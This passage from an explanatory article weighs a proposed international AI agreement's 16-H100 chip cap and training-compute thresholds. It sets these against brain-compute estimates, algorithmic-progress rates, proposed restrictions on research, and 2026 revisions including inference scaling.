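The ban thus begins at about the computation a brain performs by age 31. MIRI expects that a secret two-year run would be impractical and might be detected. But a program that learned as efficiently as a person would not need 10^24 FLOP. Twenty years of brain computation comes to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about 15 months at 8-bit precision. If Byrnes is right that 10^14 FLOP/s is enough, the run would take under seven weeks. The developer would legally need approval for either run, but the agreement would not require anyone to monitor the chips.

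Nobody has such a program. The cap is a much stronger barrier for today's methods, because 16 H100s would need 200 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP.

The cap does less to limit *running* models. If one H100 equals one brain, 16 H100s could run 16 human-level minds, given the right software. Across Carlsmith's full range, the number varies from a sixth of a mind to 1,600. Memory could also reduce it. Sixteen H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes, which is far less than the 100 terabytes needed to store every synapse, but enough for 12 of Byrnes's AIs with 100 gigabytes of knowledge each. For tasks that existing models can already do, Epoch AI's figure of 15 workers per chip would make 16 chips equivalent to 240 people.

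Scher and colleagues recognise this limitation. Their agreement focuses on preventing anyone from training a dangerous model. If one already existed, they write, governments would also have to control how people run models, which would require more invasive measures. The one-chip claim matters most in that situation, because someone with 16 unmonitored chips, or even one, could run the dangerous model.

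### Too strict or too loose

One critic of the cap calculated that 16 H100s would need about 2,000 years to repeat the largest training run known in 2025, which had not caused a catastrophe. The critic suggested allowing 64 chips, which would take about 50 years to train a frontier model even if algorithms became ten times as efficient. MIRI's team answered that the disagreement came mostly from the choice of training limit. Sixty-four H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in six months at 8-bit precision, so the larger cap would make it much easier to secretly break the ban.

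Some people object in principle to limiting private hardware. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten considered any restriction on what can run from an ordinary household socket "much too dystopian". The cap of 16 H100s would not restrict such use, because 16 H100s at full power use 11 kilowatts, about six times what a standard American socket can supply.

Others worry that the cap is too loose. A commenter on MIRI's explanation thought it might be possible to train a superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, or 27 hours on one H100. Governments could hardly enforce a limit that low, so the commenter argued for a plan that didn't depend on one. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs 10^20 FLOP in 28 hours. The commenter's scenario therefore requires a method that learns thousands of times more efficiently than people do, which is a much bolder assumption than human-level efficiency, though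 Carlsmith's estimate doesn't rule it out.

### Better algorithms and limits on research

A fixed cap on chips becomes weaker each year as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate that the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, governments would have to lower the cap by two-thirds each year to keep capabilities constant, and the cap would reach a single H100 in two and a half years.

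Progress may be much faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability fell. It estimated a 16-fold or 60-fold reduction per year, depending on how it combined the results. For the following year, it forecast a reduction of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

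| Yearly saving | Time until the cap must fall from 16 H100s to one | Time until a 10^26-FLOP model takes only 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 20-fold | 11 months | 18 months |
| 60-fold | 8 months | 13 months |

The fastest rates are doubtful. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* said the main estimate was too high for several reasons. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the compute needed falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. It also finds that changing some statistical assumptions could alter certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

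Even at the threefold rate, Scher and colleagues expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. They therefore propose restricting research as well as chips, which they call "controversial and normally a bad idea" but necessary. The restrictions would cover research on more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

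They are also concerned about single advances that greatly reduce the compute needed. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute than current methods. Scher and colleagues name brain-inspired AI as one field that the agreement might have to restrict, and Byrnes expects AGI to come from such methods.

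Enforcing such rules would be harder than counting chips, because a researcher can work out a new algorithm without unusual equipment. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They propose interviews, whistleblower protection, and auditors in high-risk organisations. A limit on training compute would depend heavily on these measures, because it would give researchers a strong reason to look for methods that need less compute.

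### Changes in 2026

In April, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) expanded the definition of a cluster that requires monitoring to include any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the total for 16 H100s, even if it does arithmetic more slowly than they do. MIRI's May summary kept the 16-chip cap and all the training thresholds.

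In the version published in conference proceedings in July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still considered the agreement technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They warned that more capable AI or new ways of developing it could make the agreement less effective.

One such development is the use of more compute to run models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a fellowship project at MIRI, studies whether a model can make up for less training by writing more tokens. On a test of difficult science questions, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that others reached with 111,000. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,000.

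Either way, someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could generate the extra tokens. At 10% utilisation, those chips could generate 1.6 million tokens in about three minutes, even for a model with 100 billion active parameters. But scores stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that limits on training compute are still useful, but that governments should allow for the gains from extra tokens when setting those limits.
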